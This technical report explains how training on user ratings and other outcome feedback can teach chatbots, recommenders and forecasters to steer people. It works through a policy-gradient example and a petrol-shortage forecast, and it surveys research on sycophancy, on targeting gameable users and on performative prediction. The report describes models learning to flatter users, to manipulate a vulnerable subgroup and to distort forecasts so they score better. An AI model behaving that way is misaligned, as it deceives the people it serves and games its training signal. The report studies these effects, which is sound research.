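# How training on outcome feedback turns incidental influence into learned steering

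## Influence, feedback and steering: what the words mean

Chatbots, recommender systems and forecasting models change the people who use them, if only by giving them information. Developers of many of these systems also record what users do next, such as clicks, ratings or purchases, and train the system to get more of them. Training can therefore favour an output because of how it changes a person, even though nobody asked for that change and the system does not plan it.

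Suppose a user writes to a chatbot late at night about a headache that has lasted three days. The chatbot replies that such headaches are nearly always harmless and that she should get some sleep. She feels relieved, so she presses the thumbs-up button. The company collects many of these ratings, trains the next version of the model on them, releases it and repeats the process. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) built a loop of this kind with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They explain that a company might want such a loop because the ratings are free, satisfied users come back, and the model can adapt to individual tastes.

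Three separate things may be true here. First, the answer may have had an effect, meaning that she would have stayed worried without it. Establishing this would require comparing users who received this answer with similar users who received another. Second, the rating may have rewarded that effect, because relief made a thumbs-up more likely. This would hold even if the company discarded the ratings. Third, the model itself may have changed, so that later versions soothe users more often than earlier ones did.

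An effect can go unrewarded, for instance when a relieved user closes the window without rating anything, and a system may not learn to produce an effect even when it is rewarded. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive for a behaviour "present" when the behaviour would raise the system's performance, and "pursued" when the system actually behaves that way. Between the two is a "revealed" incentive, which the system would learn to act on more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, list reasons a system may never act on an incentive, including limited data, too little training and a training run that settles on another strategy.

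An output's influence is incidental if that influence played no part in why the system produces the output. It is learned steering if training has made the influence more frequent because it raised the training signal.

### Training on outcomes

A model's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each output in each situation. It is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Reward is the number that training is meant to increase, such as 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. Outcome feedback is a training signal taken from what happens after an output reaches someone, such as a click, a rating, a purchase or a vote.

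When a model is trained on fixed labelled examples, its outputs cannot change the labels. For example, a developer who wants a model to recognise skin conditions collects photographs, asks doctors to write a diagnosis for each one, and trains the model to match the diagnoses. The doctors wrote them before the model produced anything, so the model can score better only by guessing better. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out that standard machine learning theory assumes a model's predictions do not affect the source of the data. That assumption fails with outcome feedback, because the score arrives after the output has affected someone. The score can then rise either because the answer was better or because the person has changed.

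It isn't always obvious which kind of training a system is getting. A video site can use ordinary training on labelled data to build a model that predicts clicks, then retrain it every week on the previous week's clicks. Each week's recommendations help produce the next batch of data, even though that batch looks like a fixed set of examples. Krueger and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in a system's future inputs caused by its own outputs. It can happen because the audience changes, as when a news outlet's inflammatory stories drive moderate readers away, or because the same readers come to want different things. The second case is a preference shift, a change in what a user wants or chooses that is at least partly caused by what a system showed them. In performative prediction, a related case surveyed by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, publishing or acting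 on a forecast changes the outcome being forecast.

Language-model companies often train a second model, called a reward model, on past feedback to predict how people would rate an output. They then train the policy to produce outputs with higher predicted ratings. No user is present during that stage, but users' moods still affect it through the earlier ratings. If people gave high ratings when they felt relieved, an accurate reward model will give soothing answers high scores.

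The remaining terms concern time. A horizon is the number of later steps whose reward training credits to an output. Developers commonly set it through a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, so that the credit for an output at step *t* is

r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

With γ = 0, only the first term remains. This is myopic training, which credits an output only with the reward from the same step. A longer horizon gives influence more time to increase reward. A recommender cannot make a user addicted in a single step, as Carroll and colleagues observe, but it could move the user toward addiction over many steps. Myopic training removes the credit for these slow effects. It does not remove the credit in the headache example, because the relief comes between the answer and the button press, within one step. The developer also chooses how much a step contains. If a whole conversation counts as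 one step, myopic training keeps the credit for all of the chatbot's effects on the user's mood during that conversation.

This matters mainly because feedback does not always track the user's interests. Feedback is gameable when an output can make it positive in ways that do not serve the person giving it. Relief often accompanies a good answer, but a user might also give a thumbs-up to a soothing reply about a headache that needed a doctor. That reply would be sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The next section explains how a single training update comes to favour such replies.

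### A test that leaves intentions out

If the fourth version of the chatbot soothes people more than the first did, learned steering is only one possible explanation. Engineers may have added gentle doctor–patient dialogues to the training text, or users may like short answers and the soothing ones happen to be short. To show learned steering, we have to isolate how much the user's changed mood contributed to the increase.

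Suppose the company trains the model twice from the same starting point. The first run uses ordinary ratings. The second uses the rating each user would have given if the answer had not changed her mood. Clear or correct answers still earn reward in the second run, but changing the user's mood no longer affects it. If the first model gives mood-changing answers more often than the second, by more than chance variation between runs would produce, the difference is learned steering. Any soothing the second model still does is incidental influence.

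Nobody can collect that second kind of rating from a real user. Formal methods for approximating it are described later in this report, along with the training objectives designed to remove the reward for influence. The comparison is easier in a simulation, because the experimenter programs the user's mood and can keep it fixed.

This cut-path test adapts an idea from Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022). *Discovering Agents* defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would have followed a different policy if its actions had different effects. The paper uses this idea to distinguish incidental influence from directed influence. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but the rock would be the same if the pipe were wider. In the paper's thermostat example, the adaptation happens in the design process. If a heater were rewired to cool the room, the existing thermostat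 would carry on as before, but a designer who knew about the rewiring would have built a different one. Similarly, a policy with frozen weights generally doesn't adapt, but running the training process again in the altered world would produce a different policy. The path therefore has to be cut before or during training. Disconnecting the thumbs-up button from a finished chatbot wouldn't change its answers or show how it came to give them.

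*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) describes two links that a designer might try to break in a system that selects content to maximise clicks. The content influences the user's opinion, and the changed opinion influences the clicks. The designer can do little about the first link but can remove the second by changing the objective. *Agent Incentives* (2021) works out a version in which the system's objective is predicted clicks. Changing opinions then becomes "irrelevant for improving its performance", though the system still has an incentive to deliver content that people want.

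Because the first link remains, a system with no reward for influence may still influence people a great deal. Krueger and colleagues think this is often better than rewarding a system for keeping preferences fixed, since good arguments and evidence change people too. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, are more cautious. They argue that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the thing it affects is "stable", meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. They hypothesize that political beliefs might be fairly stable in this sense.

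The test can also come back negative even if relief earned reward. If users enjoy soothing prose for its own sake as well as for the calm it brings, the second run will reward soothing prose too, and the two models may turn out alike. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* warns more generally that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as its proxy. A negative result therefore shows only that the reward for changing people, if there was one, made no difference to what the model learned.

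There are also tests for intention, which can give different results. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) say that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if the payout were guaranteed. He did not intend to destroy the car, since he would still have lit the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

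Ward and colleagues apply a behavioural version of this to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. When a user asked whether someone with a suspected heart attack should chew aspirin, GPT-4 said to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin, with a caution about allergies. Ward and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had intended the ambulance to be on its way. By this standard, a chatbot that keeps soothing users who have just said they are perfectly calm does not intend their calm. The habit may still come entirely from training that rewarded users' relief, and then the cut-path test would count it as learned steering.

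### Where "manipulation" comes apart from steering

Most public discussion of such systems uses the word "manipulation", which usually requires more than the cut-path test does, such as covertness or deliberate action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding". *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes it as involving deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason.

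The headache chatbot might not count as manipulative under either definition. It need not deliberate, and the user may know that its answer is meant to calm her. Learned steering can therefore occur without manipulation, at least on these definitions.

A model can also behave manipulatively without being rewarded for influencing people. Carroll and colleagues note that a language model can pick up manipulative language by imitating novels and internet text. In one arm of the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the model used manipulative cues because the researchers' prompt told it to. Carroll and colleagues add that even a system with random, untrained weights could, with extremely low probability, behave in a maximally manipulative way.

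Philosophers have not settled what manipulation is. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that it is careless influence and need not be hidden. In a case Klenk borrows, a father repeatedly tells his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. The pressure is in plain view, and she feels guilty and cancels the trip. Hidden influence is also not always manipulative. For example, a patient may simply not notice what a nurse does during an operation.

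Whether manipulation requires intent is just as contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out variations of a website and keeps those that increase some target behaviour, such as purchases. The resulting website could have features that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One might deny that manipulation requires intent, insist that it does and deny that the algorithm manipulates, say that the algorithm manipulates only in a looser sense, or attribute the manipulation to a designer who took too little care. This report uses the cut-path test mainly because it gives the same result whichever of these views is right.

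European law now defines prohibited manipulation partly by its effects. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour. According to a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the ban does not require human intent to deceive. It does require that significant harm be reasonably likely, whereas influence can count as learned steering without likely harm.

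### Influence that people want

Some systems are meant to steer. Krueger and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that alerts drivers to an imminent collision. The driver hears the alarm and brakes, which prevents the predicted crash. The alert has made the algorithm's prediction false and changed its future data, which will contain fewer crashes. This is welcome because the system's goal was to reduce crashes.

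Suppose engineers train the alarm with a reward for each crash avoided, and training settles on a sharp tone that makes drivers brake. Training favoured that tone over a feeble one only because it made drivers brake, which led to reward. The alarm is a clear case of learned steering, and drivers would pay for it. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point against proposals to count all intentional influence as manipulation. Their example is software that arranges maths exercises so that students learn more, which would be useless if it did not change what students believe. They add that a person can meaningfully consent to being influenced in this way.

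What the alarm learns depends largely on what the engineers reward. If they reward accurate predictions instead, every crash the alarm prevents counts as a false alarm. Training would then tend to favour warnings too late for the driver to act on, because the crashes they predict still happen.

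## How a training update rewards influence that nobody planned

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, called updates. One of the simplest rules for turning a reward into an update comes from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. The model produces an output, a reward comes back, and the rule shifts the weights to make that output more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward. On average the shift is

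E[Δθ] = η · E[ r · ∇θ log πθ(y | x) ]

The situation, such as a user's message, is x, and the output is y. The weights are θ, and Δθ is the change in them. The policy πθ(y | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives output y in situation x. The gradient of the log-probability, ∇θ log πθ(y | x), is the direction to move the weights to make y more likely. The reward is r, the learning rate η sets the step size, and E is the average over the situations, outputs and rewards that occur.

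The rule follows from a few lines of calculus. Let R(x, y) be the average reward that output y earns in situation x. The model's expected reward is the sum, over all possible outputs, of πθ(y | x) · R(x, y). The weights appear only in the first factor, so the gradient of the sum is the sum of ∇θ πθ(y | x) · R(x, y). Because ∇π equals π · ∇log π, this sum equals the average of r · ∇θ log πθ(y | x). The expected update therefore points in the direction that raises expected reward fastest.

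The user's reaction is hidden inside R. If s is the user's state of mind after reading the output, then

R(x, y) = Σ P(s | x, y) · R(x, y, s)

where the sum runs over the possible states. P(s | x, y) is the probability that the output leaves the user in state s, and R(x, y, s) is the average reward from a user in that state. A better answer can raise R because users in every state rate it higher. An answer that is no better can raise R by moving users into a state in which they give higher ratings. Only the total enters the update, as a single number, so the rule treats the two cases identically.

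The rule also works without a model of how the output affects anyone. According to the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), the formula weights each action by its value but does not differentiate that value through the dynamics, which describe how actions change the world. A robot can learn a useful way to push a cup without equations for how the cup slides, and a chatbot can learn a persuasive sentence without any representation of the reader's mood. Williams says such algorithms essentially measure how variations in behaviour correlate with variations in reward.

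### Two phrasings of the same advice

Suppose a chatbot can phrase a piece of advice in two equally accurate ways. Phrasing A leaves 30% of users confident about the advice, and phrasing B leaves 60% confident. Confident users press thumbs-up 80% of the time and doubtful users 40% of the time, whichever phrasing they read. If a thumbs-up counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the expected rewards are

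A: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52

B: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64

In this example, one weight θ controls the choice. The chatbot uses B with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p when the chatbot uses B and −p when it uses A. Training starts at θ = 0, where the chatbot uses each phrasing half the time, and the learning rate is 1. At that point, a thumbs-up for B raises θ by 0.5, and a thumbs-up for A lowers it by 0.5.

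In 100 conversations, B gets about 32 thumbs-up and A about 26, so the average update is (32 × 0.5 − 26 × 0.5)/100 = 0.03. For any p, the expected update is p(1 − p) × 0.12. At the start, p is 0.5, which gives 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.03.

One such update moves B from 50% of replies to 50.75%. If every update equals its expected value, B reaches 90% after roughly 110 updates. Progress then slows because replies with A are too rare to compare with B often, and B reaches 99% after about 900 updates in total.

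Real updates are noisier. When each update is based on 10,000 ratings, chance typically shifts θ by about 0.004, which is small next to 0.03. When each is based on a single rating, chance dominates. Williams points out that a simple learner of this kind always has some probability of settling on the worse option, even though its updates favour the better one on average.

If we run the training again but hold the share of confident users at 30% when scoring either phrasing, both phrasings earn 0.52, so the expected update is zero and B stays at about 50%. The rise from 50% to 90% in the first run therefore counts as learned steering under the cut-path test.

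In both runs, B leaves twice as many readers confident as A does. It would do the same in a chatbot that nobody trains on ratings, but there B's frequency would never change.

The result also holds for models with more than one weight. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse training that maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. They prove that when the push toward reward is weak, a behaviour becomes more frequent in proportion to its covariance with reward, a measure of how much the two rise together. For a behaviour that a reply either has or lacks, this covariance is p(1 − p) times the gap in average reward, the same expression as above.

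The penalty limits how far the drift goes. In the two-phrasings example, B's share of replies would stop rising at about 77% with a penalty weight of 0.1, and at about 53% with a weight of 1.

Shapira and colleagues also looked for such gaps in public reward models, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's answer. On roughly 30–40% of these prompts, replies that agreed with the user's mistake scored higher on average than replies that corrected it. When the researchers sampled several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose on the prompts with this gap and fell on the others. The experiment doesn't show why agreement scored well. Raters may share the user's mistake or like being supportive, without the reply having influenced them.

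### Four conditions

The gap of 0.12 is itself a product: B makes 30 percentage points more users confident, and confidence makes a thumbs-up 40 points more likely. Writing everything out gives

E[Δθ] = η · c · p(1 − p) · (0.60 − 0.30) · (0.80 − 0.40)

where c is 1 if training credits the rating to the reply that caused it and 0 if it does not. Each of the last four factors corresponds to something the example needs, and if any one of them is zero, the chatbot does not learn to steer.

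**The outputs vary.** If the chatbot always uses A, then p(1 − p) is zero and B never gets rated, even if it would have done better. If B is merely rare, training takes longer to favor it. A chatbot that starts with B in 1% of replies would need about 900 updates to reach 50%, and then the usual 110 or so to reach 90%. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated ratings and relied only on random sampling to find better-rewarded replies. Their models behaved almost entirely well at first, but harmful replies still emerged during training.

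**The outputs change the person.** If both phrasings left 30% of users confident, they would earn the same reward. There is good evidence that wording affects people's confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers that began with phrases such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure" and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Surer wording raised people's estimates with all three language models tested. Longer explanations also raised them but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

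**The change in the user alters the feedback.** If confident and doubtful users pressed thumbs-up equally often, training would not reward making users confident. The evidence for this is weaker. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that annotators prefer more assertive outputs, but they may like the style itself rather than the confidence it gives them.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of a chatbot. The version instructed to put accuracy before agreement received an average satisfaction rating of 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the version without special instructions. People's confidence in their own opinions fell in 13.9% of discussions with the first version and 3.6% with the second, though the overall test for differences in such drops narrowly missed significance after correction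 for multiple tests.

That looks like the example's mechanism, but the most flattering version lowered confidence in 9.7% of discussions and still received ratings similar to the ordinary chatbot's. The versions also differed in tone, so lost confidence may not explain the low ratings.

The effect could run the other way. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites research in which appropriately expressed uncertainty raised users' trust and satisfaction. If doubtful users gave more thumbs-up than confident ones, the last factor would be negative and the same rule would train the chatbot to prefer A, so it would learn to steer users toward doubt.

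**Training credits the feedback to the output.** Suppose a logging error attaches each rating to a randomly chosen reply. Both phrasings then receive the average rating, 0.58, and the expected update is zero. The expected update is also zero if the company throws the ratings away, or if the effect on the rating arrives after the horizon ends.

In practice, some of the credit often goes to the wrong part of a conversation. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training chatbots in live use, describes users who give a thumbs-up to the final concrete answer but not to the early clarifying question. A reward model fitted to such ratings scores long answers higher than clarifying questions, even when the question made the answer possible.

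The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a version of the rule that multiplies each action's gradient by the sum of the discounted rewards that follow it. A reassuring remark in the first turn of a conversation can therefore get credit for a thumbs-up in the tenth, whether or not it influenced that rating. Over many conversations, the credit for irrelevant remarks averages out, while remarks that reliably raise later ratings are reinforced.

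### When the model can tell users apart

Suppose now that only 2% of users, rather than all of them, react as in the example. The other 98% dislike B and give it a thumbs-up 12 percentage points less often than A. Suppose also that the chatbot can recognise the two groups from their messages and has a separate weight for each.

The expected update to the small group's weight is 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.0006, because only one conversation in fifty affects it. This is a fiftieth of the earlier figure, but the other users' ratings don't affect that weight, so they don't offset the update. B reaches 90% within the small group after roughly 5,500 updates. The large group's weight moves toward A about as fast as the original example moved toward B. After training, the chatbot uses A with nearly everyone and B with the few users it works on.

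If the chatbot instead has one weight for all users, the small group still contributes +0.0006, but the large group contributes 0.98 × 0.25 × (−0.12) = −0.0294. The total is −0.0288, so the chatbot learns to avoid B with everyone. The total would favor B only if the small group's gain from B were more than 49 times the large group's loss. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1, so this is impossible if the large group's thumbs-up rate is at least 2.1 percentage points lower for B than for A.

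If the majority is merely indifferent, though, the +0.0006 stands alone and the chatbot slowly learns to use B with everyone.

Real networks fall between these cases. They use many of the same weights for all users, and they can distinguish groups of users only as well as the conversation reveals their differences. Williams and colleagues found targeting when 2% of their simulated users were gameable. They also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate its output, so training on annotators' ratings can teach it only gaming that works on average.

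In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared the two situations directly. They trained a small chat model with simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and based the reward on each user's emotional state at the end of the conversation. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers judge whether the poster was at fault.

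When the model was trained without seeing the users' goals, it became more likely to side with everyone. For every ten-point increase in the share of validation-seekers, it endorsed at-fault posters 3–4 percentage points more often. Endorsement did not rise measurably less for at-fault posters who asked for honesty (11 points) than for those who made no request (13 points). When the model was trained with the goals stated in words, it endorsed validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed other at-fault posters less often than before training.

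In the hidden-goal runs, endorsement spread even though most users were not looking for validation. Zhang and colleagues observe that the model rarely produced challenging replies during training, so users who would have rewarded candour had few chances to do so, and the reward seldom countered the spread. They tested this with one main model and one family of simulated users, and it is not yet known whether real users produce the same pattern.

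### Whether this is only optimisation

A sceptic could reply that this is ordinary optimisation under a new name. Training makes whatever earns reward more frequent, and in the example a confident tone earns reward.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) says that a system has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. This condition covers making a user confident as well as the paper's running example of an agent that pushes diamonds into a goal area for points. The paper leaves open whether a system needs any causal reasoning to act on such a goal.

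A chatbot's reply reaches the person who is about to score it, so training also optimises the reply's effect on that person. A chess program that learns from wins and losses, by contrast, cannot alter the rules that decide who has won.

Everitt and colleagues make a related distinction between tampering with the process that produces reward and "gaming" a reward function. A cleaning robot that earns points for collecting dust games its reward function if it learns to empty its bag onto the floor and start again. Its designers can fix this by awarding points for clean floors instead. In the two-phrasings example, the ratings contain no comparable error, because the users who press thumbs-up really are pleased. Collecting more of their ratings would only measure the 0.12 gap more precisely and make B a more reliable choice.

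The problem gets worse when the change in the person lasts. Williams's proof assumes that the probability of each reward, given the situation and output, stays the same over time. That holds in the example if no user has been changed by an earlier conversation, but not if people carry the change into their next one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this case by letting the user's reward function depend on a state of mind that the system can alter.

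In their example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure earns −100 because Bob does not want it, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later exposure earns +100. With a horizon of more than two steps, the policy that earns the most reward always exposes him. Bob would want the system never to do this before his conversion and always to do it afterwards. The total reward cannot be used to decide which of these preferences the system should have served, because the system's own actions determined which one set the score.

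## Forecasts that change what they forecast: adapting to influence and exploiting it

A bank's model predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges her a high interest rate. The higher payments make a default more likely. If she defaults, the bank records a correct prediction and trains its next model on her case.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce a mathematical theory of forecasts that affect their own outcomes. The paper founded the field that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later surveyed in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. Forecasting is a simpler case than chatbot ratings because the score measures how close the forecast is to what happens. But a forecaster can still get a good score in two ways, by adapting to its own influence or by exploiting it.

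In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because a forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, found a partial answer, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain with a drawing. The drawing is a square, with the published forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal that runs from bottom left to top right, where the outcome equals the forecast. So if outcomes respond to forecasts without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will still come true after publication.

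### Two ways to forecast a petrol shortage

Imagine a newspaper that publishes, every week, the probability that the town's petrol stations will run dry. Readers who see a high number fill their tanks. If the paper publishes θ, the true probability of a shortage is

q(θ) = 0.3 + 0.5θ

The paper can forecast by retraining on past data. Before it published anything, the stations ran dry in 30% of weeks, so the first forecast is 0.30. Publishing it raises the true rate to 0.45. After enough weeks the paper retrains and publishes 0.45, which raises the rate to 0.525. Each retraining raises the forecast by half as much as the one before, so the forecast settles at 0.60, where publishing it produces a true rate of 0.60.

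The paper scores its forecasts by squared error, (y − θ)², where θ is the forecast probability of a shortage and y is 1 in a week with a shortage and 0 otherwise. When the forecast and the actual probability are both 0.60, the expected error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

The other way is to try out different numbers, for a long stretch each, and keep whichever has the lowest error after publication. The expected error of θ is then

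q(θ)(1 − θ)² + (1 − q(θ))θ² = 0.3 − 0.1θ

The squared terms cancel, so the expected error falls linearly as the forecast rises, and the search ends at θ = 1. The paper now announces every week that a shortage is certain. The stations run dry in 80% of weeks, and the expected error is 0.20, lower than before.

The searched forecast wins even though it is 20 points too high. Expected squared error is the sum of q(1 − q), the unpredictability of the event, and (q − θ)², the squared gap between the true rate and the forecast. The retrained forecast scores 0.24 + 0 = 0.24, and the searched one scores 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. The searched forecast made shortages more common and therefore easier to predict, which reduced the error by more than the exaggeration added.

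Whether the town suffers depends on the numbers. If the stations had run dry in 20% of weeks to begin with, the expected error would be 0.2 + 0.1θ. The search would then announce 0% and the rate would stay at 20%, while retraining would push the rate to 40%.

The cut-path test from the first section distinguishes the two methods. If we hold the shortage rate at 60% while scoring every candidate forecast, the search selects 0.60 instead of 1, so its move to 100% is learned steering. Retraining never scores a forecast on outcomes it caused, because each round's data predate the new forecast. Its influence is therefore incidental, but it still raised the shortage rate by 30 points. Exploitation added another 20.

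### Stable points and optima

In the general theory, θ stands for the weights of any predictive model. The distribution map, D(θ), gives the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with weights θ. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on a data point z. The performative risk is the expected loss on the data that deploying θ brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

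The weights appear in both the loss and the distribution. A performative optimum is a model with the lowest performative risk. A model is performatively stable if, on the data it brings about, no other model would have a lower expected loss. In the petrol example, 0.60 is the stable point and 1 is the optimum.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. At a stable point, the developer never finds a reason to switch models in the data collected after deployment, although another model might do better on the data its own deployment would produce.

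Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also work out a case with two groups of people, which we illustrate with our own numbers. Suppose an outcome happens to 60% of one group and 40% of the other, and each prediction shifts the outcome's rate by a fifth of the prediction's distance from 50%. The stable predictions are 62.5% and 37.5%, and both are accurate. The optimal predictions are 66.7% and 33.3%. They exaggerate the difference between the groups and slightly widen the real one, with actual rates of 63.3% and 36.7%. The expected error falls only slightly, from 0.2344 to 0.2333.

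### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss is β-smooth and γ-strongly convex, the distribution map is ε-sensitive, and ε < γ/β. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

If the map from the model's weights to the data is ε-sensitive, changing the weights moves the data distribution by at most ε times the size of the change. The earth mover's distance measures this movement as the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. In the petrol example, ε is 0.5.

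Strong convexity means that the loss, plotted against the weights, is shaped like a bowl with a curvature of at least γ everywhere. The more sharply a bowl curves, the less its lowest point moves when the bowl is tilted. Smoothness limits the tilt, because the slope of the loss changes by at most β times any change in the data or the weights. If the model changes by one unit, the data move by at most ε, the bowl tilts by at most εβ, and the best model moves by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so εβ/γ is 0.5 in the example, and each round halves the distance to 0.60.

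Retraining can fail if any of these conditions is not met. Suppose a high forecast prompts extra deliveries, so that the true probability of a shortage is 1 − θ. Then ε is 1, which equals γ/β, and a forecast that starts at 0.3 alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 forever, although 0.5 would be accurate. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give an example in which the loss is linear instead of bowl-shaped, and the best model jumps from one extreme to the other each round, however weakly the data respond to the model.

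In another of their examples, an event happens only if its published probability is below 50%. No forecast is stable, and retraining makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1. The optimal forecast is 50%, and announcing it prevents the event.

They also simulated a lender that retrains on 18,357 real credit records, with applicants who could alter three of their ten recorded features to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly but did not settle when they responded strongly. A version that took only one gradient step per round also settled when responses were weak, even though none of the response strengths tested met the theorem's condition for that version, so the conditions guarantee convergence but are not always necessary for it.

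A second theorem bounds the distance between any stable point and any optimum at 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. When influence is weak, this bound is small, so a developer who only retrains still ends up near the optimum. In the petrol example the bound is 1, which is the whole range of possible forecasts, so it rules nothing out.

### Why an accurate forecast seldom scores best

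Squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster who cannot affect the event gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. That property disappears once forecasts have influence. If we take an accurate forecast θ and raise it slightly, the expected squared error changes at the rate

q′(θ) · (1 − 2θ)

where q′ is the rate at which the true probability responds to the forecast. This is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or is exactly 50%. At 0.60 it is 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.1, the slope of the line above. In all other cases a forecaster can improve its score by moving away from the truth in one direction or the other, unless the forecast is already at 0 or 1.

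*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which only one forecast would be accurate once made, but another scores better. This can happen even when the world dampens the forecast's influence. If outcomes' response to the forecast is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, apart from forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

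Their concern is "oracle AI", a proposed powerful system that only makes predictions and pursues no goals of its own. Maximising a score for accuracy can mean shaping the predicted events, even though such a score seems safe to train on. In their simulations with a quadratic score, the reported predictions were often wrong by more than 5–10%.

When there are two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is bounded, designers can choose scoring rules that bring the best-scoring report as close to the truth as they like. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. They also show that repeated retraining leads to accurate forecasts, so accuracy depends on how the forecaster learns as well as how it is scored. Another remedy, covered in a later section, is to ask questions whose forecasts cannot affect their own score.

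### Learning, steering and the power to steer

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, split the performative risk into two terms. Let φ be the model now in use, and let R(φ, θ) be the expected loss of model θ on the data that φ brings about. Then

PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]

The first term, the learning term, measures how well the new model fits current conditions. The bracketed term, the steering term, measures how much the error changes because deploying θ changes the data.

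If the newspaper raises its forecast from 0.60 to 1, the learning term rises from 0.24 to 0.40, because 1 is a poor forecast of something that happens in 60% of weeks. The steering term is −0.20, because the announcement makes shortages more common, so the total is 0.20.

The steering term is present even when nobody exploits it. The paper's first forecast of 0.30 had an expected error of 0.21 on the old data and 0.27 after publication, so the steering term was +0.06. Retraining minimises the first term and ignores the second, while the search minimises their sum. Hardt and colleagues call retraining ex-ante optimisation and the search ex-post optimisation. They list A/B tests, in which a company tries two versions on randomly chosen users, as one way to do ex-post optimisation. The update rule in the previous section is another, since the reward arrives after the user has reacted.

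A company that only retrains its models can end up doing ex-post optimisation if it compares several retrained models after release and keeps the one that performs best. This selection can reward auto-induced distributional shift, as the next section describes.

How much a company could gain by steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt and colleagues define its performative power as

P = max over actions f of the average over participants u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

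Here z(u) is a participant's data under present conditions, such as hours spent watching radical videos, z_f(u) is what those data would be if the company took action f, and dist measures the difference. Performative power is therefore the average change that the company's most disruptive available action would cause. (The formal definition uses a supremum, which also covers cases where no single action reaches the maximum.)

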